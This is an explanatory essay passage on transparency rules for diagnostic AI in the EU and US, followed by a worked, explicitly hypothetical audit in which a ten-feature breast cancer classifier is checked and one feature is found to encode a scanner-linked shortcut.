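In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it undermines two aims: ensuring that a model works on new patients, and helping clinicians and the model make good decisions together. A small feature set seems more promising for the first aim, because it gives the people who check a classifier a manageable number of features to test, even if clinicians never see them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions a survey in which organisations often used explanations this way, for internal troubleshooting.

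The law leaves developers considerable freedom in how they explain a classifier's output. The EU's AI Act classifies most diagnostic AI as high-risk. It requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but doesn't prescribe heatmaps, feature lists or any other method. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice, but software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Image classifiers therefore fall under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has no general rule that they must explain individual predictions. Non-binding principles that the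 FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024 encourage developers to describe a model's logic where possible.

### Auditing a ten-feature classifier

Suppose a developer selects ten of a network's 2,048 features and trains a new decision layer on them to predict breast cancer, using data from hospital A. On test patients from the same hospital, this classifier has an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.89 for one that uses all the features. Another hospital asks auditors to examine the ten-feature classifier, and they set the pass marks before they see any results. All the figures here are invented, and other pass marks could be reasonable.

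1. Compare the ten features with random ones. The auditors draw 1,000 random sets of ten, fit a decision layer to each and test them on the same patients. The classifier fails if more than 50 random sets match its AUC. Here 12 do, so it passes. A failure wouldn't mean that the predictions were wrong, but the developer could no longer claim that these ten features were special.

2. Repeat the selection. The auditors rerun the whole search on 100 resamples of the training patients, keeping all the images from each patient together. The list fails if any feature appears in fewer than 80 runs, counting a near-copy as the same feature. All ten pass, and feature 4 appears in every run. This doesn't clear feature 4 of being a shortcut, because a shortcut that works at hospital A will work in nearly every resample of hospital A's patients.

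3. Test at another hospital. The auditors keep the features, weights and decision threshold fixed and test the classifier at hospital B. It fails if the AUC drops by more than 0.05. It drops from 0.88 to 0.78, while the classifier with all the features drops only from 0.89 to 0.85. The short list has evidently lost something that the full layer still has, or depends more on something peculiar to hospital A.

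4. Check groups of patients separately. Discarding features can harm a few classes while the average hardly changes, so the auditors calculate the share of cancers found for each scanner, age group, breast density and type of cancer. A group fails if the 95% confidence interval extends below 70%. Finding 16 of 20 cancers would fail, because the interval runs from 58% to 92%, while finding 160 of 200 would pass, with an interval of 74% to 85%. At hospital B, the classifier finds 84% of 200 cancers on one scanner but only 61% of 200 on the other, so it fails again.

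5. Test the names. For each feature, two radiologists see 200 pairs of new images that cover the feature's whole range. They say which image in each pair shows more of the named sign, without knowing the feature's values or the diagnoses. A name fails if either radiologist picks the image with the higher value less than 75% of the time, or if an unrelated change to the image affects the feature as much as changing the named sign does. Nine names pass. The developer had named feature 4 "dense mass", but the radiologists are right only 56% of the time. Adding a small letter to the corner of an image raises the feature more than making the mass denser. Staff at hospital A put such a letter on images from the scanner they use for suspicious cases.

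6. Remove the suspect feature. The auditors delete feature 4, refit the decision layer on hospital A's training patients and repeat the tests. They also add the letter to images that didn't have it and measure how much the predicted probability of cancer changes:

| Classifier | AUC at hospital A | AUC at hospital B | Change when the letter is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.88 | 0.78 | +0.21 |
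| Nine features, refitted | 0.85 | 0.84 | +0.01 |

This repair would fail if the AUC at hospital B did not improve, or if adding the letter still changed the probability by more than 0.02. The second result would mean that other features also encoded the shortcut, as happened with red skin in the melanoma classifier. Here the repair succeeds. The loss of 0.03 at hospital A is no reason to restore feature 4, because that part of the accuracy came from the letter.

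The nine-feature classifier is a new model, so the auditors have to repeat the earlier steps, including the check on each scanner. They also need to test it at a third hospital, C, because they used the results from hospital B to find and fix the fault. If the AUC at hospital C is below 0.80, which is more than 0.05 lower than at hospital A, the repaired classifier fails too.
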